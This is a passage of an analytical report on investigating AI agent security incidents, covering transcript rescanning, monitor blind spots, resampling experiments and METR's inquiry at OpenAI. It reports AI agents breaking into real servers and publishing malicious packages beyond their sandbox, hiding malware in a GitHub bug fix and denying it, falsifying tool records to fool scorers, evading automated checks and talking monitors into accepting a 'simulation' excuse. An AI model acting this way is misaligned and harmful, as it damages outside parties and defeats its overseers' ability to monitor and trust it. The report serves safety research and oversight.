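The first stage makes the search affordable and costs little itself. A program that searches text for addresses at one gigabyte per second would get through all 96 terabytes in about 27 hours on a single machine. The $460,000 estimate could still be too low, because the flagged transcripts were probably longer than average (long runs are more likely to contain an address) and a top model may cost several times as much per token.

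The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes the scan as a forensic exercise that almost no other developer could match in scale. But most companies wouldn't need to match it. A business with 1,000 runs a day, at 100,000 tokens each, could have a model read a full year of transcripts for about $36,500. If a cheap first stage removed 98% of them, reading the rest would cost about $730.

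False alarms are harder to deal with. If the second stage flagged the seven real incident runs and 9,200 harmless ones, only about one flag in 1,300 would be genuine. Having another model reread the flagged transcripts would cost only about $460, but its mistakes won't be independent of the first model's, because whatever made a harmless transcript look bad to one model will often make it look bad to another. If the new model also flagged half of the harmless transcripts, people would still have 4,600 false alarms to read, compared with about nine if its mistakes were independent and occurred at the same 0.1% rate.

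People who review flags also make mistakes. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed automated warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, so those environments stayed in use longer than they should have. Someone who has just read 1,000 harmless transcripts may well dismiss the next one too quickly.

A broad question will also turn up many real cases that vary widely in seriousness. According to Anews' *Global AI companies investigating tens of thousands of security incidents* (2026), Axios reported in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of incidents in which models had done something that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Most weren't known to have caused real-world harm, and some came from tests that deliberately tried to provoke bad behaviour. Even if a model can find such cases by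 itself, skilled people have to sort them.

A two-stage search can also miss harmful transcripts at either stage. If the first stage keeps 90% of them and the second catches 90% of those, the search finds 81%. A company can estimate how many the first stage missed by having a model read a random sample of the transcripts that stage discarded. Reading 100,000 transcripts would cost about $5,000. If none of them contained a break-in, the true rate would probably be below one in 33,000, but there could still be up to about 14,000 break-ins among the 472 million transcripts that Anthropic's first stage set aside. To test whether a search misses such rare cases, the company could plant copies of known incidents in the archive, with the addresses and wording changed, and count how many the search finds.

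### Missing records and shared blind spots

A monitor can search only the transcripts in the archive, and a company may not know which ones are missing. Anthropic believed its first search had covered the relevant runs, and learned otherwise only because it had promised transcripts to METR. A list of every run, kept separately from the transcripts, would make such gaps much easier to notice.

Sometimes no monitor checked the transcripts at the time, and only the raw text remains. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's safeguards against help with bioweapons failed to cover its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people used those platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the recording of flagged messages,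 so there are no old alerts to review. If the exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens, Anthropic could have a model run the missed check on all of them for about $266,000.

A more serious objection to the whole argument is that the new monitor may share blind spots with the agent and the old monitor. People rescanning an archive will often use a newer model from the company that built the agent, and the two models may have been trained on much of the same data. If the agent's reasoning contains a bad argument that models of that family tend to misjudge as sound, the newer model may misjudge it too. The example with 100 harmful runs assumed that the new monitor would catch 95. If it misjudges the same arguments as the old monitor, it might catch only the same 90, and the rescan would find nothing new.

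The Mythos 5 case suggests that this can happen, because a monitor built on Opus 4.8 accepted the agent's claim that its targets were simulated. A monitor from another developer might be less likely to accept such a claim, but that would need testing. A text pattern matches regardless of what the agent argues, which is a good reason to keep some simple checks in the search. When Anthropic scanned for addresses, Mythos 5's arguments about simulations didn't affect whether its transcript went on to the second stage.

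### When the harm has already happened

A rescan couldn't prevent the false tip or the January break-in. The Philadelphia police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip unacceptable, even though their filters had marked it as spam and nobody had wasted time on it. A good real-time monitor would have helped the people affected far more than a search ten weeks later.

A late discovery can still prevent the next incident. After the October review, Anthropic stopped running some public tests and moved others offline, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*. It also ran its new detection and blocking tools on the cases from that review, and The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that they blocked every one. A perfect score on the cases that inspired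 a tool isn't strong evidence about other cases. Recorded incidents are still useful for testing because they show what agents really did, while invented tests often miss details that matter. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes OpenAI testing its monitoring systems on both recorded and simulated incidents.

Companies also have a reason not to search their old transcripts, because legal duties to report an incident begin when a company knows about it, as The Next Web points out. After the October disclosure, the Trump administration said that AI companies must notify affected parties and deal with security incidents involving their models. A company can avoid having anything to report by never searching its archive, and a thorough search may bring angry officials and bad headlines. Anthropic searched despite this incentive, but it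 would be unwise to rely on every company to do the same. A duty to search, at least after a similar incident elsewhere, would fix the problem more directly than a shorter reporting deadline.

### Whether later detection deters a model

Security cameras deter some thieves even when nobody is watching the screens, but stored transcripts are less likely to deter agents in the same way. A run of Claude that ends in January has nothing to lose if someone discovers its misconduct in August, whereas an employee could still lose their job. The transcripts might still deter the run if the model cares about what happens to its successors, or if training has made it cautious about records in general.

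Models may well know enough about monitoring to respond to it. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that, according to Anthropic's 2026 risk report, models may understand how developers oversee them better than researchers believe. But models won't necessarily respond by behaving well. Some of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to falsify their transcripts because they thought a scorer would read them.

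In its old instructions for CVE-Bench, CAISI told agents that their actions would be monitored and that looking up exploits online would make them fail. CVE-Bench still had the highest rate of successful cheating in CAISI's search. This is only weak evidence that such warnings don't deter cheating, because the agents mostly cheated by crashing servers, which the warning didn't mention, and CAISI reported no comparison with agents that weren't warned.

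OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports evidence for the same conclusion. Models with high rates of what OpenAI calls metagaming, which roughly means reasoning about the test itself, respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. If a sense of being watched improved behaviour, we would expect them to respect warnings more often in the tests. However, a model that recognises a test may think its actions there are harmless, which is different from thinking that nobody will ever read the transcript.

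Developers could try to deter misbehavior by training models on what a rescan finds, but this might teach a model to avoid the words that triggered the search. With this problem in mind, Anthropic modified a classifier it had built for its training environments to avoid rewarding models for evading it. The risk is lowest if a rescan's verdicts go to investigators and are not used in training. Until someone shows that agents behave better when they expect a later search, developers should justify rescanning by the incidents it finds.

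## Finding out why an incident happened

Searching an archive can reveal that an agent broke into somebody's server, but not why, and even a complete transcript may not show the reason. Anthropic gave two different explanations of the same Claude Mythos 5 run within six weeks, though it had the full transcript both times.

### The steps and their weaknesses

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) contains the later explanation and describes most of the methods in this table, including their faults.

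| Step | What it needs | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Build a timeline | Numbered actions and results, with a note of each compaction | Knowing how the run ended makes earlier steps look more deliberate than they were |
| Read the stated reasons | The original plan log rather than a summary | The model may leave out what drove it, or write a justification |
| Form rival explanations | A prediction from each one that could turn out wrong | Investigators may test only their favourite |
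| Question the model at points in the transcript | The same model version and the transcript up to that point | The wording of the question affects the answer |
| Resample with one detail changed | The same, plus a simulator to answer the model's tool calls | The model may notice the simulator, and it inherits everything it did before the restart |
| Examine internal activity | The model's weights and tools for reading its internal states | The tools can produce explanations that aren't true |
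| Check the training data | Records of training and earlier versions of the model | A habit that was common in training may have nothing to do with the incident |

A company that rents its model can build the timeline, read the reasons and propose explanations by itself. It can question or resample the model only while the provider still offers the same version, and usually only the developer can examine the model's internals or its training.

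Reviewing the action record once with the reasoning hidden is worthwhile. When Anthropic removed the reasoning from the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor that had missed the case flagged about 50% of the actions instead of 1%. The reasoning can persuade a human reader in the same way, and that seems to have happened to some extent in July.

### What Mythos 5 did and what it wrote

In the exercise, Mythos 5 had to break into a fictional company's system and retrieve a secret. According to the prompt, there was no internet access. By action 30, the model had found credentials that gave it access to the real internet. It then read in a document that one of the company's users regularly installed a certain Python package, which nobody had registered on PyPI. Between actions 60 and 69, it decided to publish a malicious package under that name and wait for the user to install it.

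The agent needed an email address to open a PyPI account, and trying to get one took up most of the next 1,300 actions. It tried one email provider after another, looked for a phone number to register with, and tried to get money to pay for one. It published the package at around action 1,400 and used stolen credentials to enter a security company's database. It was preparing another package when the session timed out at action 1,881.

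The harm to outsiders began at around action 1,400, but investigators need to look more than 1,300 actions earlier, when the model made the decision and its reasoning was noticeably different. At action 81, it wrote that PyPI's protection against bots "smells like the REAL internet". Before action 82, it wrote that uploading to the real PyPI would be an attack on the real world and not okay, and then that it was fairly confident the internet was simulated. According to Anthropic's July account, the model reached this conclusion because it didn't recognise the authorities behind the security certificates, which were genuine, and because the systems gave the year as 2026, which was correct.

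In July, Anthropic largely accepted what the model had written. It reported that Mythos 5 believed the package registry was part of the simulation, and it called the models' belief arguably reasonable because the prompt had told them they were offline. It criticised how far Mythos 5 had gone, but described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (getting a model to behave as its developers intend). In September, Anthropic withdrew this, saying it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said it believed. It explained that it had been in a hurry to disclose the incidents.

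A log is stronger evidence of what a model wrote than of why it acted. If the transcript is genuine, the text before action 82 proves that the model wrote at that point that the registry was simulated. The text is also a good source of hypotheses about motive: the model may have sincerely believed this, or it may have been looking for a reason to carry on. The text can't prove which is true, because the model would have written much the same thing in either case. An investigator who has only the log should therefore report that the model wrote that the registry was simulated, not that the model believed it.

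### Testing whether the model believed in the simulation

At least four explanations fit the plan log. Mythos 5 may have reasonably believed that everything was simulated. It may have known that the internet was real and written the opposite. It may not have cared either way, or it may have kept going mainly because it had already started. These explanations predict different behaviour when the evidence changes. A model that reasonably believes it is in a simulation should stop once it sees enough evidence that it isn't, while a model that doesn't care should carry on whatever it sees.

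Anthropic first checked whether Mythos 5 could recognise the signs. It showed separate instances of the model each tool result from the run, without the rest of the transcript, and asked whether the result came from a real or a simulated system. The instances judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model's reasoning had clearly described a result that way only three times, or for about 1% of actions. For 72% it described the results as part of the simulation, and for the remaining 27% it didn't address the question.

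The gap between 79% and 1% probably exaggerates the bias. The separate instances were asked a direct question, whereas the model in the run was working on other things. They also hadn't read the prompt's statement that there was no internet access, which gave the model in the run a decent reason to distrust a realistic web page. But that reason should have been much weaker by the five-hundredth realistic page than at the first.

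Anthropic then cut off the transcript at many points in the run, inserted a message from a human asking whether the model's actions might affect real systems, and recorded the answers. Shortly after the model committed to the upload, about 88% of answers acknowledged a possible effect. By action 250, this had fallen to about 15%. After the first compaction, at around action 870, it was close to zero, and it stayed there while the model published the package. If the model had been following the evidence, it should have become more willing to admit a real effect as signs that the systems were real accumulated.

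The second compaction, at around action 1,690, replaced much of the run's history with a summary. The figure then jumped to about 40% before settling at around 30%, so the accumulated text may have contributed to the model's earlier certainty.

These answers are weaker evidence than they look, because a restarted model writes a new answer based on the transcript, and nobody can check whether it matches whatever led to the original action. The answers also depend on how the question is presented. When Anthropic described its question as a private note that operators wouldn't read, the share of answers admitting possible harm rose from 13% to 27%.

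When the model admitted a small chance of harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it stopped or limited its actions in only 7% of cases. In 56%, it took back the admission and said the environment was certainly simulated. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When the questioner pointed out that it was going ahead anyway, it called the 5% a "lazy hedge" and lowered the figure to 1 or 2%. Nothing about the target had changed between the two answers, so they can't both have been honest reports of what the model believed.

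Resampling gave stronger evidence because it measured what the model did. Anthropic reran Mythos 5 from action 58, before the model had done any harm, and from action 67, when it was about to commit to the upload. In some reruns, Anthropic added details that made the network look more real, such as information about genuine certificates. In reruns from action 67, these details raised the share in which the model wrote that its target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the sandbox stayed at about 45%. In one rerun, the model wrote that the package index looked either real or like a very complete simulation, and that it was proceeding regardless.

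This result is evidence against the model having reasonably believed it was in a simulation, because its stated belief changed and its behaviour didn't. But information about whether the host was real did have some effect. When Anthropic added a line to a tool result stating that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica, the model never uploaded the package by the original route. In 22% of these reruns, it looked for a simulated way to upload it instead. This change in behaviour also counts somewhat against the idea that the model had known all along that the host was real, since the line would then have given it no new information. But the line may just have removed its excuse for uploading the package.

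Another experiment tested whether the model was carrying on out of momentum. Anthropic inserted a message saying that only systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of reruns when it read this message immediately before acting, in 55% when one turn of its own activity came in between, and in 40% when three turns did. Without the message, it never stopped. The message stayed in the transcript unchanged, so a few turns of the model's own work were apparently enough to outweigh it in many reruns.

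Anthropic's revised diagnosis combines biased reasoning, in which the model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing, with recklessness, a tendency to keep trying to solve the task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic did not say that Mythos 5 had lied, because it did not find that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone.

### Other causes in the other Claude runs

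The same methods led to a different diagnosis for Claude Opus 4.7, which wrote plainly that it had reached a real company's website. It attacked the site anyway because the company shared a name with the exercise's fictional target and the site was reachable from the exercise. When Anthropic resampled parts of one run, the model acted against the site in about 69% of reruns. Adding a registration record for a years-old business made almost no difference (67%). A banner on the site saying that access was not permitted reduced the figure to about 23%, and nearly all of the remaining actions were reading pages or data. A firm note from the operator reduced the figure to zero.

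Opus 4.7's mistake was therefore mainly about what it was permitted to do. If investigators had assumed that all the models were confused about whether the websites were real, they might have tried to make real websites easier to recognise, which wouldn't have stopped this attack.

The case also shows how easily questions can lead a model. Opus 4.7 said yes in 75% of answers when asked whether it had authorisation. When it was then asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that it did not cover such a system. The follow-up question strongly suggests its own answer, so the concession is poor evidence of what the model had assumed during the attack.

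Another conclusion from July, about the internal research model, also needed correcting. Anthropic had taken the model's decision to call off its attack as a cautiously hopeful sign about newer models, but in the later reruns the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have had about a 43% chance of stopping within 100. But if whatever kept it going in one stretch also kept it going in the next, it might have continued indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

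Part of the cause in that run was that the model's assigned target had shut down automatically after 24 hours, which left the model with a task it couldn't finish. Anthropic reran the model with instructions that allowed it to end a broken task without penalty, and in every rerun it did so within four turns of finding the target gone. Giving the model this option is an easy fix, but investigators might not have thought of it if they had looked only for faults in the model.

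### Looking for the cause in training

Anthropic also used tools that translate a model's internal activity into words. The results weakly suggested that Mythos 5 had unwritten doubts about the simulation, but Anthropic regards them as inconclusive because the tools' output can include fabricated details.

To find out where the biased reasoning came from, Anthropic built 12 simulated scenarios that tended to provoke it and had another model score the results from 1 (best) to 10. Mythos 5 averaged about 4. Several older models did worse, averaging up to 5.9, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 averaged under 2. In a separate simulation of a hacking exercise with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, and no other model exceeded 39%. Biased reasoning by itself can't explain why Mythos 5 stood out, since those older models scored worse on it.

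Anthropic then searched the records of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. Mild biased reasoning appeared in 3.4% of Mythos 5's attempts early in this stage and 2.0% late in it. This decline suggests that the rewards did not directly encourage it. In about 0.025% of attempts, the model excused reckless or dishonest behaviour by saying that the environment was simulated. Many of these attempts were at computer tasks where a flaw made the intended solution unavailable. The model was right that those tasks were simulated, which may have taught it to assume a simulation whenever it was unsure.

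Anthropic now says that leaving certain tasks out of Mythos 5's training was a mistake that probably also contributed to the model's behaviour. These tasks reward the model for accepting that it can't succeed. Anthropic had trained one version of the model with early examples of them and one without. It suspected that the examples made the model lazy, and it released the version without them, which its employees found much more usable.

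To test this, Anthropic took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through reinforcement learning and trained it with a wider range of such tasks. The average score for biased reasoning fell from about 5.2 to 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model. The method resembles resampling, but the researchers changed one detail of the training instead of the transcript. The result is good evidence that the tasks help, but weaker evidence that their absence caused the incident, because training can reduce a behavior that had another cause. Anthropic concluded that it could not identify a single root cause.

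### The attack in the UK AI Security Institute's tests

On the morning of 28 July 2026, security staff at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the staff running the test began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found that it had submitted malicious code to a real open-source project on GitHub. They stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. The activity had begun on 25 July, and the test had no monitor on the agents' reasoning.

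AISI then reviewed all 122 runs of the exercise, which involved seven models, and found 19 unauthorised actions in ten runs. Nine of those ten were among Mythos 5's 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The tenth was one of 35 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

The worst run lasted 34 hours, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026). The agent was supposed to break into a simulated company network. It searched the internet for anything connected with the exercise and found a repository whose name matched one of the exercise's keywords. The repository led it to another developer, whose email domain matched an entry in its own network records. Neither developer was involved in the test. The agent concluded that a machine in the exercise would automatically install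 one developer's software, so it hid malware in a working bug fix and offered it to the project. When a bystander warned that the code was malicious, the agent denied it and vouched for its own work from another account. The maintainer rejected the code.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so a hidden network fault, Anthropic's explanation in July, can't have been the cause here. A different operational fault did contribute. In some runs, a badly configured prompt made the task seem impossible within its limits. But AISI found that agents also acted this way in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. Comparing runs with and without a fault is a simple way to test whether the fault explains the behavior, and it requires transcripts of both.

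The plan log was full of contradictions. Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* quotes the agent ruling out one method early on because causing real-world harm was "completely off the table". It then wavered over whether it was in a simulation. Later it wrote, "This is happening on real GitHub, so the consequences are genuine", and continued the attack. An investigator could call the run an honest mistake or a deliberate act, depending on which passage they chose. In August, AISI said it couldn't yet tell when the agent had understood that its actions were real.

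The log also had a gap where another model, which was summarising the agent's reasoning, apparently refused to continue because the reasoning was about deceiving people. The log recorded the refusal in place of a summary. A summarising model with safety training may be most likely to refuse at the passages investigators need.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) had access to the models' full reasoning for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They compacted the transcript into a summary at the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code, then added facts to the summary suggesting that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test. They then either let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with a simulator answering its tool calls, or asked it directly about the maintainer and the scope of the exercise.

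With about four added facts, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16 facts, it still attacked in every rerun. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25. Five of the other six models in this comparison also often attacked in situations where they said, if asked, that doing so would cause real harm. When the question was only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answers and actions was clear in only three models, including Mythos 5.

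AISI's 16 facts had no effect here, although Anthropic had found that a single line about the real internet stopped the PyPI upload. Anthropic's line was unambiguous, appeared in the latest tool result, and had to influence the model for only a few turns. AISI's facts were part of a longer summary, and the model had up to 50 turns to drift away from them. The momentum effect in Anthropic's experiments would produce this sort of difference, but nobody has tested both designs on the same transcript.

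### Whether other models would have done the same

Investigators can also run a different model from the same point in a transcript, which helps show whether the problem lies with one model or with the situation. Anthropic did this for three of its own incidents, starting just before the harmful actions. The table gives approximate shares of reruns in which the model did not take the harmful action on the next turn.

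| Model restarted | Mythos 5 run | Internal research model's run | Opus 4.7 run |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model that produced the run | 23% | Near 0% | 17% |
| Opus 4.8 (older) | 80% | 25% | 48% |
| Opus 5 (newer) | 100% | Near 0% | 48% |
| Mythos 5.1 (newer) | 85% | 75% | 82% |

Mythos 5.1 did well throughout, but Opus 5's results ranged from perfect to very poor depending on the transcript. A developer who replayed only the Mythos 5 run might have concluded that Opus 5 had solved the problem.

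The original models probably look worse in this comparison than they should. Anthropic chose restart points where it knew the original model had gone ahead, but did not select points this way for the other models. The newer models were also continuing another model's work for a single turn. Running every model through a whole task from the beginning avoids both problems. Mythos 5 still did far worse when tested this way in the simulated hacking exercise, with severe harm in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1.

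Anthropic published its assessment of the AISI incident on 23 October, the same day as AISI's. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that Anthropic restarted models from one point in the transcript, and that Mythos 5 began the GitHub attack in 83% of reruns, compared with between 0% and 13% for three other models. These results suggest the problem is specific to Mythos 5, whereas AISI's experiments suggest it is more common. The restart points may partly explain the difference. AISI's models took over when the malicious code was ready to submit, and a model may be more likely to finish an attack than to start one.

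Another problem with all of these replays is that the environment really is simulated. A model that correctly says so and then attacks might not attack real people. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their replays because it recognised the simulation too often. Opus 5.5 never attacked, but its reasoning suggested that it sometimes suspected a test of its alignment, so its good record is hard to interpret too. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating harmful behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even if the model said it was in one, as Mythos 5 did when it was on the real internet.

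### Whether written reasoning reflects the cause

Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects what actually produced the model's answer. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice examples in which the right answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions and wrote plausible reasons that didn't mention the pattern. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints about the answer to test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet switched to the hinted answer, its reasoning mentioned the hint only 25% of the time, compared with 39% for DeepSeek's R1.

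The hints in these tests were easy to use, so the results may make plan logs look less useful than they are. When METR ran a similar test in 2025 with hints that took several steps of working to use, the models' reasoning almost always showed the working. It is harder for a model to do a long calculation without writing anything down than to lean towards (A).

Much of a long cyberattack resembles the calculation, because the agent has to keep track of many details. Mythos 5 had to remember the package name, the missing email address and the blocked providers over more than a thousand actions, and it recorded all of this in detail in its log. Deciding that the internet was simulated took very little reasoning, so a bias could have changed that decision without showing up in the log. Plan logs are therefore likely to be better evidence of how an agent meant to do something than of why it was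 willing to do it.

In AISI's study, Järviniemi and colleagues found that, depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs with an attack contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. If a log doesn't mention harm, the model may not have considered it, or may have responded to the possibility without writing about it. Either way, a search for agents that knowingly did harm would miss many of these runs if it relied on their written reasoning.

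Bad reasoning can be informative even if nobody knows whether the model meant it. The researchers listed 15 kinds of argument about the maintainer that they judged clearly invalid and counted how often each model used them. Mythos 5 used them most. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, although human developers who use Claude have such files too. Every invalid argument the researchers found favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Some lean in that direction isn't surprising, because the exercise gave the models some reason to expect simulated people. But a merely careless reasoner would also have made at least a few mistakes in the other direction, which would have hindered the attack.

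## Giving outside investigators access

AISI and Anthropic both studied Mythos 5's attack on the GitHub project, and their findings suggested different answers about whether other models shared the problem. If Anthropic alone had been able to read the transcript, nobody outside the company would have known that the question was unsettled.

A developer also has a stake in what an investigation finds. A badly configured test is easy to fix, whereas a fault in training may mean retraining a model or withdrawing it, and either finding could lead to a lawsuit. Even an honest developer chooses which dates, runs and search terms to examine, and readers of its report can't see what those choices left out. To its credit, Anthropic corrected its July explanation in September, but the organisations its models had attacked couldn't check the reasoning behind either version.

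### What an outsider needs

On 28 July 2026, METR published a proposal for investigating such incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants companies to track cases in which agents act against their users' intentions, and wants independent researchers to lead, or at least review in depth, the investigations of the worst cases. The investigators would establish what the agents did, how their reasoning changed, whether they deceived people, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. They would also look for the training runs that reinforced the behaviour and judge whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

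| What investigators need | What they can't do without it |
|---|---|
| Complete transcripts, or the environments the agents ran in | Look beyond the runs that the developer considers important |
| A way to check completeness | Tell an inactive agent from a missing file |
| The models involved | Test whether an agent's stated reasons affected what it did |
| Interviews with staff | Understand how the developer collected the data and set up the test |
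| Searches of the training data | Find out whether training rewarded similar behaviour |
| Freedom to publish | Show readers that the developer hasn't removed the worst findings |

METR also proposes retraining models without particular parts of their training data to see whether the behaviour disappears. This is expensive, and only the developer can do it.

Outside investigators have found it hard to get the freedom to publish. In 2025, METR reviewed the safety tests OpenAI had run before releasing gpt-oss-120b, a model anyone can download. METR made 17 recommendations, but a nondisclosure agreement required it to send its public summary to OpenAI for approval (METR, 2025).

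### Six days at OpenAI

The day after METR published the proposal, it reached an agreement with OpenAI that covered much less. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. They could investigate seven questions about the period from 26 June to 13 July.

| Agreed question | METR's answer |
|---|---|
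| Which models took part, and what were they for? | About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol |
| What were their instructions? | To break into a program through one specified weakness; other agents later sent them requests |
| What happened, in what order? | Agents set up the message board on 8 July, found Hugging Face credentials on 10 July and broke into its servers on 11 July; most runs had ended by 12 July |
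| What was their reasoning? | Most hoped to learn how the scorer worked, and they often recognised that the attack was out of scope |
| Did they conceal their actions? | They falsified tool records and evaded automated security checks, but rarely wrote about hiding from people |
| Did they work together? | About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files |
| Did the test itself contribute? | Yes, because many of its tasks were impossible (30–40%, by its creators' estimate), which led agents to look for ways to cheat |

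OpenAI asked for the last question, which was worth asking but concerned a possible cause outside the company. The agreement prevented METR from investigating several possible causes inside OpenAI. METR could not examine how training had produced the behaviour, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, or whether the attack was part of a wider pattern.

Within those limits, OpenAI gave the team about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' original reasoning and a copy of the main message board, and nine of its researchers answered questions in some depth. The team had no direct access to OpenAI's data systems, but it could ask for more data and received some several times. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 in free computing credits.

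Most of the credits paid for AI models to read the transcripts, many of which were millions of tokens long. If they averaged five million tokens, one person reading 250 words a minute would have needed about 180 working years to read them all. OpenAI at first let the team process 40 million tokens a minute and had raised the limit to 400 million by the last visit. At that average length, the increase would have cut one pass through all the transcripts from almost three hours to about 16 minutes. The team made twelve such passes, each looking for a different kind of behaviour. In one, it searched for agents that tried to warn a human about the cheating or the attack. It found between three and six that considered doing so and none that did.

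The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the investigators had to estimate them. They found places where an agent had seen the time, for example by running a command that prints the date, and estimated the times in between. When they tested this method by hiding a known time and estimating it from the others, the typical error was about 12 seconds. A few estimates were much further off in stretches with few known times, one by about nine hours. OpenAI could have saved the investigators this work by recording a time with every action.

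### How the findings changed

OpenAI originally planned a single two-day visit. If the inquiry had ended there, METR would have published far less, and some of it would have been wrong.

| Visit | Transcripts available | What METR could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 200 more | Nothing with confidence; the full copy of the message board arrived late on the last day |
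| 5–6 August | The same 285 or so | What kinds of message agents sent and how they reasoned about ethics, but not how sophisticated their coordination was |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 in total | Which agent had written almost any given message, how the large projects developed, and that agents had falsified tool calls |

Before the third visit, for example, METR believed that "PHASEONE", a word that appeared often on the message board, referred to a stage of one of the agents' projects. METR learned from the larger set of transcripts that it was part of an agent's name. The agent that most often went by that name was one of the main organisers. It had assigned work to others hundreds of times, and sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active.

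On 3 August, METR sent OpenAI a detailed request for broader data, but said it was willing to publish without it if the report described the gaps. OpenAI chose to go ahead without it because collecting everything would take much more time. METR then picked 15 messages about the Hugging Face attack, searched the transcripts for the agents that had written them, and found only three. OpenAI repeated the search with about 300 messages, traced a quarter of them, and invited the team back to work with a more complete set. Estimating how much was missing seems to have persuaded OpenAI to offer more data after METR's earlier request had not.

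The way OpenAI selected the transcripts may explain part of the gap. OpenAI built the first set by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems. That would favour agents that carried out the attack over agents that had organised other work on the board. For the last visit, it searched for the board's location, a simple method that METR could understand and check.

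### What the inquiry couldn't establish

The date range left out some of the most serious events. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and they kept breaking into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. METR's report covers the attack on Hugging Face in detail but has very little on how agents came to control part of OpenAI's infrastructure.

Some activity was also missing within the date range, mostly because agents' containers had reset or transcripts had ended early. METR's completeness check could only partly measure the gaps. It traced messages from the main board, and the final search had selected transcripts that mentioned that board. Both the check and the search could have missed an agent that attacked Hugging Face without using the board. Hugging Face's server records would provide a separate test. The Decoder reports that the company counted roughly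 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, and an investigator could check how many of them appear in the transcripts.

The most damaging restriction was probably that the team couldn't access the research model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident and said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. The team therefore couldn't resample the model from points in the transcripts, which Anthropic had done with Mythos 5. METR's analysis classified 97 of 100 agents as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, based on what the agents had written. Nobody tested whether the agents would have stopped if the scorer had been irrelevant.

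GPT-5.6 Sol, which did most of the reading, was also one of the two models in the attack. It produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, with errors that the team was sometimes slow to notice, and it tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository, with a harmless-looking description. The model's summary didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. An AI that did a second reading suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too concerning, since the other agents had approved it.

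METR saw no sign that GPT-5.6 Sol was lying, but is not confident that it would have noticed. Having another developer's model review a sample of the transcripts would be a sensible precaution, as would having people read some in full.

OpenAI could also redact anything in the report that wasn't already public, apart from a general description of the inquiry's scope and terms. It removed some details of how it had trained and used the research model. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of original reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30, citing intellectual property. METR paraphrased many of the others. It left out one passage, in which an agent considered whether falsified tool calls could make its cheating look legitimate, because METR wasn't sure enough of the meaning to paraphrase it. If the public report had quoted the passage, other researchers could have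 tried to interpret it themselves.

### Whether the inquiry was independent

Critics say nobody should call the inquiry independent. OpenAI chose the dates, had to agree to the questions, selected the data and could redact the result. It also decides whether METR gets access again, which gives METR a reason to soften its criticism. They argue that OpenAI got good publicity from an outside investigation without facing real scrutiny, and that METR should have refused to continue unless OpenAI widened the scope.

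METR concedes part of this. It writes that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected its judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but it stands by its substantive claims. It also says that OpenAI was forthcoming, that staff made time for questions during a very busy period, and that the exercise sets a strong precedent. According to a statement at the top of the report, OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions except where the text notes it.

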